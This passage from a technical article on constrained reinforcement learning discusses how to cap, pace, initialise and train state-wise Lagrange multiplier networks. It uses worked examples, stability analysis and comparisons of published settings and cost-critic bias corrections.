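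A better version of clamping depends on the sign of the violation. If a state's penalty is at or above the cap and its violation is positive, the program drops that state from the multiplier's loss, so the state's own violations can't raise the penalty further. If the state has slack, it stays in the loss and its penalty can fall as usual. Updates at other states can still push the raw output over the cap, so the policy should also use a clipped value.

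A third approach is to limit the multiplier network's weights. After each update, a projection moves them to the nearest point in a bounded set, as the convergence proof of Yu and colleagues requires. This keeps the penalties bounded if the states are bounded, but the set does not correspond to any particular λ_max. The projection also changes penalties that are well below the limit. If it shrinks all the weights of a linear output layer by 10%, every raw output falls by 10%.

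The fourth approach is gradient clipping, which Yu and colleagues use in place of the projection in their experiments. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) do the same in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*. They divide the learning rate by the length of the gradient whenever that length exceeds 1, so that no step is longer than the learning rate. This limits how far one extreme batch can move the weights, but not how far the weights can move over many steps in the same direction.

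A short run may hide the difference. Ma, Liu and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.000005 and update the multiplier every 12 gradient steps. Under their clipping rule, the weights can move a total distance of at most about 0.42 in a million gradient steps. This bounds the penalty in practice, but the bound depends on the length of the run rather than the task.

Another option is to leave the penalty alone and limit its effect on the policy. The public library FSRL has a setting for scalar multipliers, taken from the PID method of Stooke and colleagues, that divides the policy's loss by 1 + λ. With one multiplier per state, the weight on cost would become λ/(1 + λ), which is never more than 1. In the batch of 256, the three extreme states would then supply about 2% of the summed cost gradient instead of 54%.

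For a scalar multiplier, this division changes only the length of the policy's step. With a multiplier per state, it also changes each state's relative weight. A state with λ = 1 would have half the reward weight of a state with λ = 0, so a shared policy network might favour reward in safe states over good behaviour near hazards. The raw penalty would still grow and take a long time to fall.

### What published implementations use

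Most published implementations use softplus and give little information about caps. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reimplements FAC for simulated driving with a softplus output on the multiplier network. Yu and colleagues use softplus in both versions of their algorithm.

| Implementation | Output layer | Cap on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FAC, Ma and colleagues | Linear, listed for all networks together | None listed; 2 is a threshold for reading the result |
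| Joint synthesis, Ma, Liu and colleagues | Linear, listed for all networks together | λ_max in the theory, no value listed |
| Reachability constraints, Yu and colleagues | Softplus | λ_max in the theory, no value listed |
| FAC in SafeRL-Kit, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | Softplus | None listed |
| Regression to a target, Zhang and colleagues | Not stated | None listed; ρ is at most 5 |

The two linear entries are probably incomplete, because each comes from a single row that covers the policy, the critics and the multiplier network. A purely linear multiplier would violate the requirement that penalties be non-negative. Anyone who reimplements these methods should set the output layer explicitly.

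FAC's threshold of 2 for an "infinite" multiplier cannot have capped the network's output, because the network produced penalties above 2 in one of the episodes described earlier.

### What a cap costs

A cap that is too low allows violations in states that could be safe. In the one-parameter example from the first section, the policy chooses θ = 2 − λ and the constraint θ ≤ 1 requires λ = 1. If λ is capped at 0.5, θ cannot fall below 1.5, which exceeds the limit by 0.5. More training will not help, because λ is already at its cap.

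In a multiplier network, a cap that is too low first affects the feasible states where breaking the constraint earns the most reward. These states need a high penalty and are often at the edge of a hazard. The cap also makes them look infeasible, because their penalties reach the same limit as those of states from which no policy can satisfy the constraint.

Ma, Liu and colleagues state that the cap must exceed the largest optimal multiplier of any state that has a safe action. The multiplier then reaches the cap only at states with no safe action, so the cap doesn't change the solution at the other states.

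Yu and colleagues ask for more, because they also want the policy to ignore reward completely in infeasible states. They prove that training with capped multipliers gives the same optimal policy as their original problem only in the limit as λ_max goes to infinity. The proof splits the Lagrangian into a feasible and an infeasible part. In the infeasible part, the multiplier sits at the cap and the policy minimises

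−return + λ_max × worst violation.

For any finite cap, the return still has some influence. It disappears only in the limit.

The split relies on the policy being able to choose its action in each state independently. A policy network cannot quite do this, because the same weights affect its actions in many states. Raising the cap to get slightly safer behaviour in an infeasible state can therefore make behaviour worse in a feasible one, as in the batch of 256. The equivalence proof does not account for this effect.

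Another part of the same paper gives a reason for a lower cap. Yu and colleagues bound the error in the policy's gradient by a sum of two terms, one for the reward critic and one for the safety critic, which predicts the worst violation. The safety critic's error is multiplied by λ_max. In their theory, the critics converge before the policy moves, so the error vanishes whatever the cap, but in a real run it never vanishes completely.

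Suppose the reward gradient has size 1 and the cost critic's gradient is wrong by 0.05. A penalty of 2 adds an error of 0.1, while a penalty of 100 adds an error of 5, which is five times the reward gradient. Random variation between batches also grows in proportion to the penalty, so its variance grows with the square of the penalty.

A cap only slightly above the needed penalty can reduce oscillation. In the one-parameter example with single gradient steps, λ overshot to 1.18 and θ fell to 0.89. With a cap of 1.05, θ falls only to 0.97. But setting such a cap requires knowing the needed penalty to within 5%, and nobody knows it that precisely for thousands of different states.

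### How to choose a cap

The most practical starting point for choosing a cap is the ratio behind Ma and colleagues' threshold of 2. At the optimum, the reward gradient and the λ-weighted cost gradient cancel, so λ should be about the size of the reward gradient divided by the size of the cost gradient. Ma and colleagues use the ratio of the average gradient norms, which they call the simplest choice, and leave a more careful design to future work.

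The cap has to exceed the largest penalty that any feasible state needs, so basing it on an average is risky. Suppose 90 boundary states need a penalty of 1 and another 10 need a penalty of 11. The average is 2, and a cap of 2 would leave those 10 states in violation.

A more cautious version would compute the ratio separately for each state:

|∇_a Q(s, a)| / |∇_a Q_c(s, a)|

where ∇_a is the gradient with respect to the action. It would use only states whose predicted cost is near the threshold, take a high percentile such as the 95th and add a margin, perhaps a factor of two. States where the cost gradient is almost zero need to be left out, because dividing by it would give a huge and meaningless number. This procedure is a suggestion that follows from the optimality condition, and its percentile and margin are guesses.

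The required λ depends on the units of the reward and the constraint, so a cap from one project is a poor default for another. If the reward in the one-parameter example were ten times larger, the required λ would be 10 instead of 1. Ma and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.2 in their speed-limit tasks but left them unscaled in their navigation tasks. A constraint measured in metres will also need a different cap from one that counts unsafe steps.

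Worst-case bounds avoid the guesswork but can give absurdly large values. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the cap to be high enough that the smallest possible reduction in cost outweighs the largest possible gain in reward. Its inequalities imply that a cap is sufficient if

λ_max > R_max / [(1 − γ) × γ^T × H × P]

where R_max is the largest reward per step, T is the number of steps over which the cost is discounted, H is the smallest non-zero difference between two costs and P is the smallest non-zero sampled probability of reaching a state. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99, T = 100, H = 1 and P = 0.01, this gives about 27,000. Such a cap would prevent numerical overflow and not much else. With the critic error of 0.05 from the earlier example, it would allow an error 1,350 times the size of the reward gradient.

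Experiments with a fixed penalty give a better idea of how large the cap should be. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested a method that has no multiplier network and subtracts κ × max(0, violation) in every state. By a standard theorem, this gives the same solutions as the constrained problem if κ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier, which is nearly the same condition as for a cap. When κ was too small, the cost sometimes failed to converge. The learning curves were almost identical for all values of κ that were large enough, and they recommend values above 5. A cap of 5 to 10 would be a sensible first try for similar driving tasks with the same reward scale.

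A second run with twice the cap is a useful check. If violations fall clearly, the first cap was probably too low for some feasible states. If they stay the same and the return drops or becomes less stable, the higher cap is probably adding penalty in infeasible states, and the lower cap is better. The comparison needs several random seeds, because differences between seeds can easily hide the effect.

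Changing the constraint can also reduce the number of states that need a cap. Ma, Liu and colleagues use a safety index, a score that combines the distance to an obstacle with the speed of approach. The constraint requires the agent to keep the score low, or reduce it if it is high. If the index accounts for approach speed properly, the agent has to brake while it can still avoid the obstacle. A badly chosen index requires actions the agent cannot perform, which creates new infeasible states.

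Their algorithm therefore adjusts the index during training to reduce the remaining violations. In 100 simulated trajectories of an obstacle-avoidance task, 15% ran into an infeasible state with the initial index, 1% with the learned one and 30% with a hand-designed one. The method adds another learner, which has to change even more slowly than the multiplier network, and its constraint requires measurements of distance and approach speed. It also still needs the cap, which scales the signal that trains the index.

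## Setting the speeds of critic, policy and multiplier

A cap limits the penalty, but the penalty can still swing between zero and the cap if it changes faster than the policy can respond. The usual advice is to have the cost critic learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier network slowest.

The multiplier should update most slowly because the policy has a sensible best response to a fixed multiplier, which is θ = 2 − λ in the one-parameter example from the first section. The multiplier's objective, λ × violation, is linear in λ, so its best response to a fixed policy is zero when there is slack and the cap when the policy breaks the constraint. A very fast multiplier would therefore switch the full penalty on and off, and the policy would keep changing in response.

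### The one-parameter example in continuous time

In the example, θ and λ should both settle at 1. Let x = θ − 1 be the violation and y = λ − 1 the error in the multiplier. If both learners take very small steps, they follow

dx/dt = −x − y

dy/dt = ηx

where η is the speed of the multiplier relative to the policy. One unit of time is how long the policy takes to close about 63% of the gap to its best response. (The equations ignore the floor that keeps λ from going negative.)

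Together they give x″ + x′ + ηx = 0, the equation of a damped spring. Its solutions have the form e^(st), where

s² + s + η = 0, so s = (−1 ± √(1 − 4η))/2.

The error decays without oscillating if η is at most 1/4, because both roots are then real and negative. Above 1/4, the roots are complex and the system oscillates. The single-gradient-step run in the first section used the same step size for both learners, so η was 1 and λ overshot.

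The swings always shrink in this model, but they shrink more slowly when the multiplier is faster. Each swing is about 3% as large as the one a full cycle earlier at η = 1, 37% at η = 10, and 73% at η = 100.

A slow multiplier gives smoother convergence but allows more constraint violation during training. Since λ changes at a rate of η times the violation, it can rise from 0 to 1 only after the policy has accumulated a net violation of 1/η, which is 4 units at η = 0.25 and 100 units at η = 0.01.

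The limit of 1/4 is specific to this example. If the objective is ½h(θ − 2)² and the constraint is g(θ − 1) ≤ 0, oscillation starts at η = h²/(4g²). A flatter objective (h = 0.1) lowers the limit to 0.0025, because the reward pulls the policy back only weakly. Doubling the scale of the cost (g = 2) divides the limit by four. A ratio of speeds that works on one task can therefore fail on another, or on the same task after someone rescales the cost.

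### Adding a cost critic

So far the multiplier has responded to the true violation. Suppose it responds to an estimate q, which follows the true value at speed κ relative to the policy:

dq/dt = κ(x − q)

dy/dt = ηq

The policy equation stays the same. The characteristic equation becomes

s³ + (1 + κ)s² + κs + κη = 0

and the Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check for whether all the roots have negative real parts, shows that the system is unstable once η exceeds 1 + κ. In other words, the multiplier has to be slower than the policy and the critic combined. Oscillation starts much earlier.

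| Critic speed κ | Oscillates when η is above | Unstable when η is above |
|---|---|---|
| No lag | 0.25 | Never |
| 10 | 0.24 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 1.1 |

A critic ten times faster than the policy has almost no effect on the threshold at which oscillation starts, but one ten times slower lowers that threshold by a factor of ten. In the unstable cases, the floor at λ = 0 would stop the swings from growing forever, so the result would be a cycle that never dies out.

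This example illustrates the idea but does not model deep networks. It has one state, no noise and a one-parameter policy. The policy is updated with the true gradient of the cost, so only the multiplier depends on the critic. In a multiplier network, the effective speed also differs between states, because it depends on the kernel k and on how often each state appears in the batch. The numbers in the table should therefore not be used as settings.

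The critic can also be much slower than its learning rate suggests. In FAC, the critic trains towards the cost just incurred plus 0.99 times the prediction of a slowly updated copy of itself, and the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update. If the copy updates at every gradient step, it lags by about 200 steps. Suppose a better policy lowers the true future cost by the same amount in every state. Each 200-step refresh of the copy then corrects only about 1% of the remaining error, so the critic needs about 200/0.01 = 20,000 gradient steps to correct 63% of it. A multiplier that updates every 12 steps updates about 1,700 times in that period. Raising the critic's learning rate doesn't shorten this delay, though errors that differ between states usually fade faster.

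### What the convergence theorem requires

Yu and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for their reachability method, which bounds the worst future violation. The critics, the policy and the multiplier network have step sizes β₁(k), β₂(k) and β₃(k) at update k. Each sequence must have an infinite sum, so that learning does not stop too early, and its squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of noise fades. The ratios β₂/β₁ and β₃/β₂ must also approach zero.

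A multiplier that is always 100 times slower than the policy does not satisfy the last condition, because the ratio of their step sizes stays at 0.01 instead of shrinking towards zero. Step sizes of k^(−0.6) for the critic, k^(−0.8) for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier would satisfy all the conditions. After a million updates, the multiplier's step would be about one sixteenth of the policy's, and that fraction would keep shrinking.

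The proof uses this separation to treat the learners one at a time:

1. The critics are so fast that the policy and the multiplier look frozen to them. They converge to the correct values for the current policy.
2. The policy then has correct critics and a multiplier that hardly moves. It descends to a local minimum of the Lagrangian.
3. The multiplier is so slow that the policy has always finished responding to it. It ascends to a local maximum, and the two together form a local saddle point.

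The third stage corresponds to the exact-minimiser column of the table in the first section, where λ approached 1 without overshooting. By the theorem, the policy converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal solution of the constrained problem. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence or limit constraint violations before convergence.

Yu and colleagues list several gaps between the theorem and their experiments. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, but their robots have continuous ones. It also requires smoothness conditions that nobody has established for neural networks in general, and step sizes that add up to infinity, which no real run is long enough to achieve. In practice, they only try to keep the critic's learning rate above the policy's and the policy's above the multiplier's.

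The quadrotor settings only roughly match the theorem's conditions. The critic and the policy finish with the same learning rate, and the multiplier speeds up relative to the policy during training, whereas the theorem requires it to slow down. The theorem is a good argument for the order of the speeds, but practitioners can't use it to decide how large the gaps should be.

### Published learning rates and update intervals

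Researchers set a learner's speed through its learning rate and its update interval, the number of gradient steps between updates. The table divides the rate by the interval to give a rough average speed for the policy and the multiplier. It includes the settings from *State-wise Safety in Autonomous Driving via Lagrangian-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Seo, 2025), a master's thesis that tested FAC and also added a multiplier network to PPO. Learning rates are in millionths, and an arrow shows a rate that falls during training.

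| Method | Critic rate | Policy rate | Multiplier rate | Interval: policy, multiplier | Multiplier speed / policy speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAC, navigation, Ma and colleagues | 80 → 1 | 30 → 1 | 50 → 5 | 4, 12 | 0.56 → 1.67 |
| Reachability, quadrotor, Yu and colleagues | 100 → 1 | 20 → 1 | 0.6 → 0.1 | 4, 12 | 0.01 → 0.03 |
| Reachability with PPO, Yu and colleagues | 300 → 0 | 300 → 0 | 100 → 0 | Not listed | 0.33 (rates only) |
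| FAC, Seo | 1,000 | 5 | 0.05 | Not listed | 0.01 (rates only) |
| PPO with a multiplier network, Seo | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | Not listed | 1 (rates only) |
| Regression to a target, Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1, 200 (5 steps each time) | 0.0025 |

The ratios range from 0.0025 to 1.67, so there is no standard setting. Some of the spread arises because the algorithms differ. Zhang and colleagues use regression instead of ascent, so their gradients differ in size. The PPO methods collect a large batch and typically take many policy steps on it, so the policy changes faster than its learning rate suggests.

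FAC's settings reverse the intended order by the end of training, when the multiplier changes faster than the policy. The multiplier starts with a higher learning rate than the policy and is slower overall only because it is updated less often. The policy's rate then falls by a factor of 30 and the multiplier's by a factor of 10, so the multiplier ends up 1.67 times as fast as the policy. Because both rates fall linearly, the multiplier overtakes the policy only in the last 5% of the schedule. The reversal therefore can't explain oscillation earlier in training, but it is in effect when training produces the final policy. If the multiplier's rate fell to 1.67 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the ratio of the two speeds would be the same at the end as at the start.

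Ma and colleagues introduced the different update intervals because alternating gradient updates converged poorly in practice. They took the idea from delayed policy updates in other actor-critic methods and from generative adversarial networks, in which two networks are also trained on opposing objectives. They write that the intervals, together with a delayed start for the multiplier, made training much more stable, but they do not report a run without them.

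Zhang and colleagues wait much longer, updating the multiplier every 200 steps, because their update relies on the policy having nearly converged for the current penalty. Their critic and policy share one learning rate and both update at every step, so only the multiplier is on a separate time scale. The paper lists one set of hyperparameters for all the methods it compares, so the plain multiplier network may also have updated every 200 steps. If it did, the long delay was not enough to stop its oscillations.

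### Why the rates of networks and scalars are not comparable

In the quadrotor experiments, Yu and colleagues start the multiplier network at a learning rate of 0.0000006 and use 0.0003 for a baseline with a scalar multiplier. The network's rate is 500 times smaller, but its penalties do not necessarily change 500 times more slowly.

Under Adam, a scalar multiplier moves by about one learning rate per update when the gradient keeps the same sign, or 0.0003 here. In a network, every weight moves by about one learning rate, and the effects on the output add up. With the quadrotor's 12 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units, the network has about 69,000 weights and biases. If all of them push the penalty at a state in the same direction, the penalty changes by

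0.0000006 × (the sum of the sizes of all the gradients ∂λ/∂w).

This equals the scalar's 0.0003 if the sum is 500, which needs an average gradient of only 0.007 per weight, so the two multipliers could well move at similar speeds. The network's true speed will be lower if the states in a batch pull the weights in different directions, or if the penalty is close to zero, where softplus has almost no slope.

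The comparison also depends on network size, input scaling and optimiser, so a learning rate chosen for a scalar multiplier, or for a network with a different architecture, is a poor starting point for a multiplier network. The change in λ(s) on a fixed set of states over, say, 1,000 gradient steps is more informative. The last column of the table of published settings has the same problem, because equal weight changes in a policy network and a multiplier network can change their outputs by very different amounts.

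### Experiments that vary the learning rate

Seo tested learning rates of 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.03 for a multiplier network while keeping the policy's rate at 0.0003. The task was Point Goal, in which a simple robot must reach a target while avoiding hazards, and training lasted 1,000 epochs of 30,000 steps each. Only the lowest rate kept a useful return. At 0.003, the return began to fall after about 400 epochs and ended near zero, while the multiplier climbed from about 200 to about 500. At 0.03, the multiplier rose quickly and varied widely, and training was highly unstable. Seo recommends a rate for the multiplier network similar to the policy's.

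The sweep shows that a rate can be too high, but it only weakly supports matching the policy's rate, because 0.0003 was the lowest value tried and a lower one might have worked better. Seo also does not report the number of random seeds.

The result at 0.003 also looks more like steady growth than oscillation. Seo updates the multiplier from the cost incurred in each state, and the thesis suggests that the cost limit was zero on tasks other than Car Button. If so, the update signal is never negative and never lowers the multiplier. The learning rate then mainly determines how high the penalty is by the end of training. The highest workable rate could be quite different with a limit above zero.

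Seo's listed settings for FAC give the multiplier a learning rate 100 times lower than the policy's, but the agents' cost still fluctuated strongly in a similar task with a car-like robot. Seo attributes this to a conflict between the safety penalty and soft actor-critic's bonus for random actions. If the comparison used those settings, a large gap in learning rates was not enough for stability.

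*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also tests learning rates, but it varies the rate of an extra learner, not the multiplier's. This learner estimates the probability that even the safest policy will violate the constraint from a given state. States with a high estimate contribute less to the multiplier's update. In the paper's theory, the estimator learns at a speed between those of the policy and the multiplier. The multiplier is a scalar clipped to a fixed range, not a network, and does not depend on the state.

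Making the estimator either faster or slower reduced the reward. The paper's explanation for the slow case is that, while the estimator is still learning, the multiplier may grow so large that the policy can no longer pursue reward. This would be another case of a multiplier changing faster than a learner it depends on. However, the published curves for this test show only reward and cost, so they do not confirm that the multiplier grew.

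Seo's sweep runs from the policy's rate to 100 times that rate. No experiment in these papers compares lower rates for a multiplier network while keeping everything else fixed, so the case for making the network slower than the policy rests mostly on theory and on what researchers found workable.

### A smaller rate or a longer interval

A learning rate of 0.00001 at every step and one of 0.00012 every 12 steps give the same average speed, but they behave differently.

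In the one-parameter example, suppose we update the multiplier only after the policy has fully settled, using a step of size b. The violation is then −y, so each update changes the multiplier's error from y to (1 − b)y. With b = 0.5, the error halves at each update. With b = 1.5, it changes sign each time, so the penalty is alternately too high and too low. Above b = 2, the error grows.

Now suppose b = 3 and the multiplier is updated every 12 time units. The average speed is 3/12 = 0.25, which would cause no oscillation if the multiplier moved continuously. With the long interval, however, each update multiplies the error by −2, so it changes sign and doubles. Giving the policy time to adapt between updates does not make an oversized step safe, so a practitioner who lengthens the interval should not raise the learning rate to compensate.

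A smaller rate with frequent updates keeps each change small and averages out more noise. Under plain gradient ascent, 12 small steps on independent batches add up to a movement with about 29% of the random variation of one step 12 times as large. The multiplier also always uses the latest policy and critic. Its disadvantages are:

- **More violations during training.** A new hazard needs a certain penalty, and a multiplier with a tenth of the rate needs ten times as much accumulated violation to reach it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents violate constraints more often early in training. They attribute this to exploration near the boundary of the feasible region, but a slow multiplier would add to it.
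- **Slow recovery from a penalty that is too high.** If the slack is at most 0.1, a separate multiplier with a step size of 0.01 needs at least 1,000 updates to fall by 1, and one with a step size of 0.001 needs 10,000. The policy stays too cautious in the meantime.

A longer interval gives the policy and the critics time to adapt to a fixed penalty, so the next update uses a better estimate of the violation. It also saves some computation. But the penalty becomes outdated between updates. If the policy starts to exploit a new shortcut past a hazard, an interval of 200 allows up to 200 more policy steps before the penalty changes.

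Long intervals between multiplier updates are worst for rare states. If each update uses one batch of 256, a state that makes up 0.1% of the replay buffer appears in a multiplier update about once every 53 gradient steps with an interval of 12, and once every 885 steps with an interval of 200. Taking several gradient steps on fresh batches at each update would shorten the gap between appearances.

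A long interval between multiplier updates also makes Adam's momentum average over more gradient steps. The common setting of 0.9 averages over roughly the last 10 updates, which is 120 gradient steps with an interval of 12. Yu and colleagues list a setting of 0.99, which averages over about 100 updates, or 1,200 gradient steps. The multiplier may therefore keep rising after the violation has gone, which adds to the lag that causes oscillation. Lower momentum in the multiplier's optimiser would be worth trying when the interval is long.

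Neither option removes spill-over between states. In the earlier example with a safe state A and a dangerous state B, one update raised the penalty by 0.3 at A and by 0.9 at B. At a tenth of the learning rate, the increases are 0.03 and 0.09, so the penalty at A still moves in the wrong direction. The lower rate slows forgetting in proportion, which helps if the agent soon returns to B, but not if it stays away for most of the run.

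### Choosing the speeds

The critics should update at every gradient step, and the policy at every step or every few steps. For the multiplier, a moderate update interval, such as 12 steps, is a reasonable start, and the learning rate is the main setting to tune. The effect of changing the learning rate is easier to interpret than that of changing the interval, because it doesn't also change the multiplier's staleness or the optimiser's memory.

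One way to choose the multiplier network's learning rate is to measure how quickly the policy and critic respond to a change in its output. After some training, the practitioner freezes the multiplier network, multiplies its output by a constant such as 1.2, and counts the gradient steps until the predicted cost levels off. This count includes the delays of both the policy and the critic. The learning rate should then be low enough that typical penalties change by only a small fraction, perhaps 10%, over that many steps. The procedure follows from the analysis of the example, but the 10% is a guess.

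Without such a measurement, a ratio of about 0.01 between the multiplier's and the policy's average speeds is a reasonable first try for methods built on soft actor-critic, since Yu and colleagues start there. Runs at a third and three times that ratio would show whether it is in a sensible range. If the learning rates fall during training, the multiplier's should fall by at least the same factor as the policy's, so that the multiplier does not end up changing faster than the policy.

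On some tasks, any multiplier learning rate low enough to prevent oscillation also allows too many constraint violations during training. Damping can help because it lets a faster multiplier settle without large swings.

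## Starting the multiplier and trusting the cost critic

Early in training, the cost critic's predictions are close to meaningless, and carefully chosen update speeds do not help if the estimated violation is wrong.

### What an untrained critic does to the penalty

A newly initialised critic usually predicts small random values around zero. With FAC's threshold of 10, every state then seems to have a slack of about 10. With a threshold of 0.1, predictions between −0.2 and 0.3 give violations between −0.3 and 0.2, so a state's penalty rises or falls at random.

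Suppose the first policy has a true discounted cost of 30 in every state, the threshold is 10 and the critic starts at 0. By the estimate in the previous section, the critic needs about 20,000 gradient steps to correct 63% of this error, so its prediction passes 10 only after about 8,100 steps. If the multiplier network updates every 12 steps, its first 680 or so updates all go in the wrong direction.

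Critic errors that push the multiplier down have little effect on a scalar multiplier that starts at zero, because the max(0, ·) in its update rule stops it from going negative. A softplus network's raw output has no such floor, so it can drift into the flat part of the curve, where it recovers slowly. The critic's error shrinks with training, but the penalty accumulates past violations, so the effect of the error remains until violations of the opposite sign cancel it.

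### Setting the starting penalty

The simplest way to control the starting penalty is through the bias of the network's last layer. If the rest of the raw output is near zero, softplus turns a bias of 0 into a penalty of about 0.69 and a bias of 20 into a penalty of about 20.

Seo tested biases of 0, 20, 40 and 60 in the PPO version of the multiplier network, on the Point Goal task:

- With a bias of 0, the first 300 epochs looked much like training without a constraint. The return rose quickly, then gradually fell as the penalty grew.
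- A bias of 20 gave the most stable training and kept the return high.
- Biases of 40 and 60 over-constrained the policy, which settled early on a poor solution.

The cost fell steadily in all four settings. It ended higher with a bias of 0 than with 20, although the two penalties eventually reached similar values. Seo's explanation is that a policy formed under a weak penalty responds less to a strong one later. That is plausible, but Seo does not report the number of random seeds, so the difference could also be due to chance.

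The best value did not carry over to another task. On Car Button, where a car-like robot must press the right button among more obstacles, a bias of 20 made training unstable, and Seo went back to 0. Large starting values also destabilised FAC in preliminary runs.

The units of the cost may be part of the reason. In Seo's setup, each step in a hazard adds at most 0.2 to the cost, while touching a moving obstacle or pressing the wrong button adds 1. A penalty of 20 per unit of cost therefore subtracts at most 4 for a step in a hazard but 20 for either of the others.

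The harm from biases of 40 and 60 may also be specific to this setup, because the cost limit was probably zero, and with a limit of zero the penalty can never fall. With a positive limit it can fall, but slowly. At the pace worked out in the previous section for a slack of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, going from 20 to zero takes at least 20,000 updates. When the cost limit is small, starting the multiplier too low is therefore safer than starting it too high.

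The multiplier starts at a chosen penalty λ₀ if the bias is ln(e^λ₀ − 1), which is −2.25 for λ₀ = 0.1 and 0.54 for λ₀ = 1. The ratio of reward gradient to cost gradient, suggested earlier for choosing a cap, is a better guide to λ₀ than a value from another task, but estimating it requires critics that have already trained for a while.

### Delaying the first update

FAC delays training the multiplier network until the predicted cost nears the threshold, which avoids the period when the cost critic is least accurate. In the example above, this delay would skip most of the 680 wrong updates.

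The drawback is that the penalty cannot respond to violations during this period. A discounted cost of 30 corresponds to an unsafe action on about 30% of steps. If the agent takes one environment step per gradient step, it takes about 2,400 unsafe actions before the critic's prediction reaches 10. Ordinary dual ascent would not have prevented them, because it would have been lowering the penalty throughout, but a higher starting penalty might have prevented some.

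The delay also relies on the cost critic, whose errors it is meant to guard against. If the critic keeps underestimating cost, the multiplier starts late or never. Averaging the predictions over states can also hide danger. If the predicted cost is 2 in 95% of states and 40 in the other 5%, the average is 3.9, and a rule based on it would never start the multiplier. Ma and colleagues do not specify how close the prediction must be or whether they average it.

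A safer variant would start with a moderate penalty, hold the multiplier network fixed, and begin training it once the cost critic's predictions roughly match the discounted costs of recent episodes. This comparison needs no extra data because the agent already collects those episodes. No published experiment seems to test this combination.

### How critic errors move the penalty

Errors in the cost critic do more damage than errors in the reward critic. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy can still improve when all its reward predictions are wrong, as long as the better actions rank higher. But dual ascent compares the predicted cost with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 10, the true cost is 10.5 and the predicted cost is 9.5, the penalty falls even though the policy is breaking the constraint.

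A constant error in the critic shifts the point where training settles. In the one-parameter example, suppose the critic underestimates the violation by 0.2. The multiplier stops moving when the predicted violation is zero, which happens at θ = 1.2 and λ = 0.8. The policy then exceeds its limit of 1 by 0.2, the same amount as the critic's error. If the critic instead overestimates by 0.2, training settles at θ = 0.8 and λ = 1.2, and the policy earns less reward than the limit allows.

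Overestimation does much more harm when the threshold is small. Suppose a safe state has a true cost of 0, but the critic predicts 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. No policy can lower the true cost further, so dual ascent keeps raising the penalty for as long as the error persists, as if the state were infeasible. With a threshold of 10, the same error would be harmless. Setting the threshold above the critic's typical error in safe states is therefore sensible, although it permits more real harm.

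A scalar multiplier is partly protected from critic errors because it responds to their average. If the critic's cost estimate is 2 too high in half the states and 2 too low in the rest, the errors cancel. In a multiplier network, the penalties in the two halves diverge, except where generalisation averages them.

### Why critics tend to underestimate cost

The policy is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, so it tends to pick those whose cost the critic underestimates, and the critic's errors do not average out. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's error for each is independently +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The lower of the two predictions is 9.9 three times out of four and 10.1 otherwise, so its average is 9.95.

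The critic then learns from its own low predictions. If choosing the lower prediction subtracts 0.05 at every future step, the discounted error adds up to about −5 at γ = 0.99, so a true cost of 10 appears as about 5. This is a worst case, since a policy network changes gradually and is also trained to increase reward. But the underestimation should get worse as the penalty rises, because predicted cost then has more influence on the choice of action.

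Wu and colleagues measured this bias by comparing the costs predicted by soft actor-critic with a scalar multiplier against the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. They found severe underestimation and frequent constraint violations on two tasks. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison with 1,000 episodes for two methods that learn only from fresh data. Both consistently underestimated cost, so old data in a replay buffer is not the only cause. None of these tests used a multiplier network.

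### Making the predicted violation more reliable

**Taking the larger of two critics.** Zhang and colleagues train two cost critics and use the higher prediction, both in the critics' training targets and to compute the violation. With the errors from the example above, the higher prediction averages 10.05 instead of 9.95. This counteracts underestimation but can overestimate the cost. In safe states where each critic is wrong by +0.2 or −0.2, a threshold of 0.1 produces false violations in half the states with one critic and in three quarters with the larger of two. The method also requires a second critic and its slowly updated copy.

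**Averaging over actions.** When a policy chooses actions at random, the predicted cost varies with the action sampled. Zhang and colleagues average over five actions per state, which cuts the standard deviation of this noise to about 45% of its original value. Averaging does not remove errors that the critic makes for all five actions. With two critics, each policy gradient step requires ten cost predictions per state. Zhang and colleagues do not test the averaging and the two critics separately, so it is unknown how much each contributes to their method's stability.

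Wu and colleagues add a margin for uncertainty to the cost estimate. They train four to six cost critics that differ only in their initial weights, and use the mean prediction plus k times the standard deviation. Suppose four critics predict 8, 9, 10 and 11, and the threshold is 10. The mean is 9.5, which is below the threshold, but with k = 0.5 the estimate is 10.06, so the penalty rises.

In their tests, removing the margin (k = 0) clearly increased violations, and on two of the tasks the policy never learned to satisfy the constraint. A larger k lowered the cost but could also reduce the reward. Adding critics generally lowered the cost too, though the effect was small on easier tasks and each extra critic adds computation. The margin reflects only disagreement between critics. If they all underestimate the cost by similar amounts, the margin is small and the estimate stays too low.

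A practitioner could correct for the cost critic's error by measuring the average gap between predicted and actual cost over real episodes and adding it to the violation. This takes few episodes for a scalar multiplier, but a multiplier network needs the gap in each region of the state space, which takes many more.

Gao and colleagues correct the cost critic's bias locally. They store recent unsafe states and add a cost to new states that resemble them, giving this added cost more weight when the critic underestimates and less when it overestimates. In their tests, this corrected the bias more accurately than paired critics did. Replacing the added cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 reduced the return, and 5 caused more violations than 3, so a uniform increase is a poor substitute. The method has to search for similar states at every step. With a multiplier network, it might also penalise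 the same hazard twice, once through the added cost and once through a higher λ(s).

**Using observed cost.** Seo's multiplier update uses the cost incurred in each state, so critic errors do not enter it, although they still affect the policy. However, the constraint now covers only the present step. In the braking example, a car 30 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s incurs no cost until it crashes, so the update does not raise the multiplier there.

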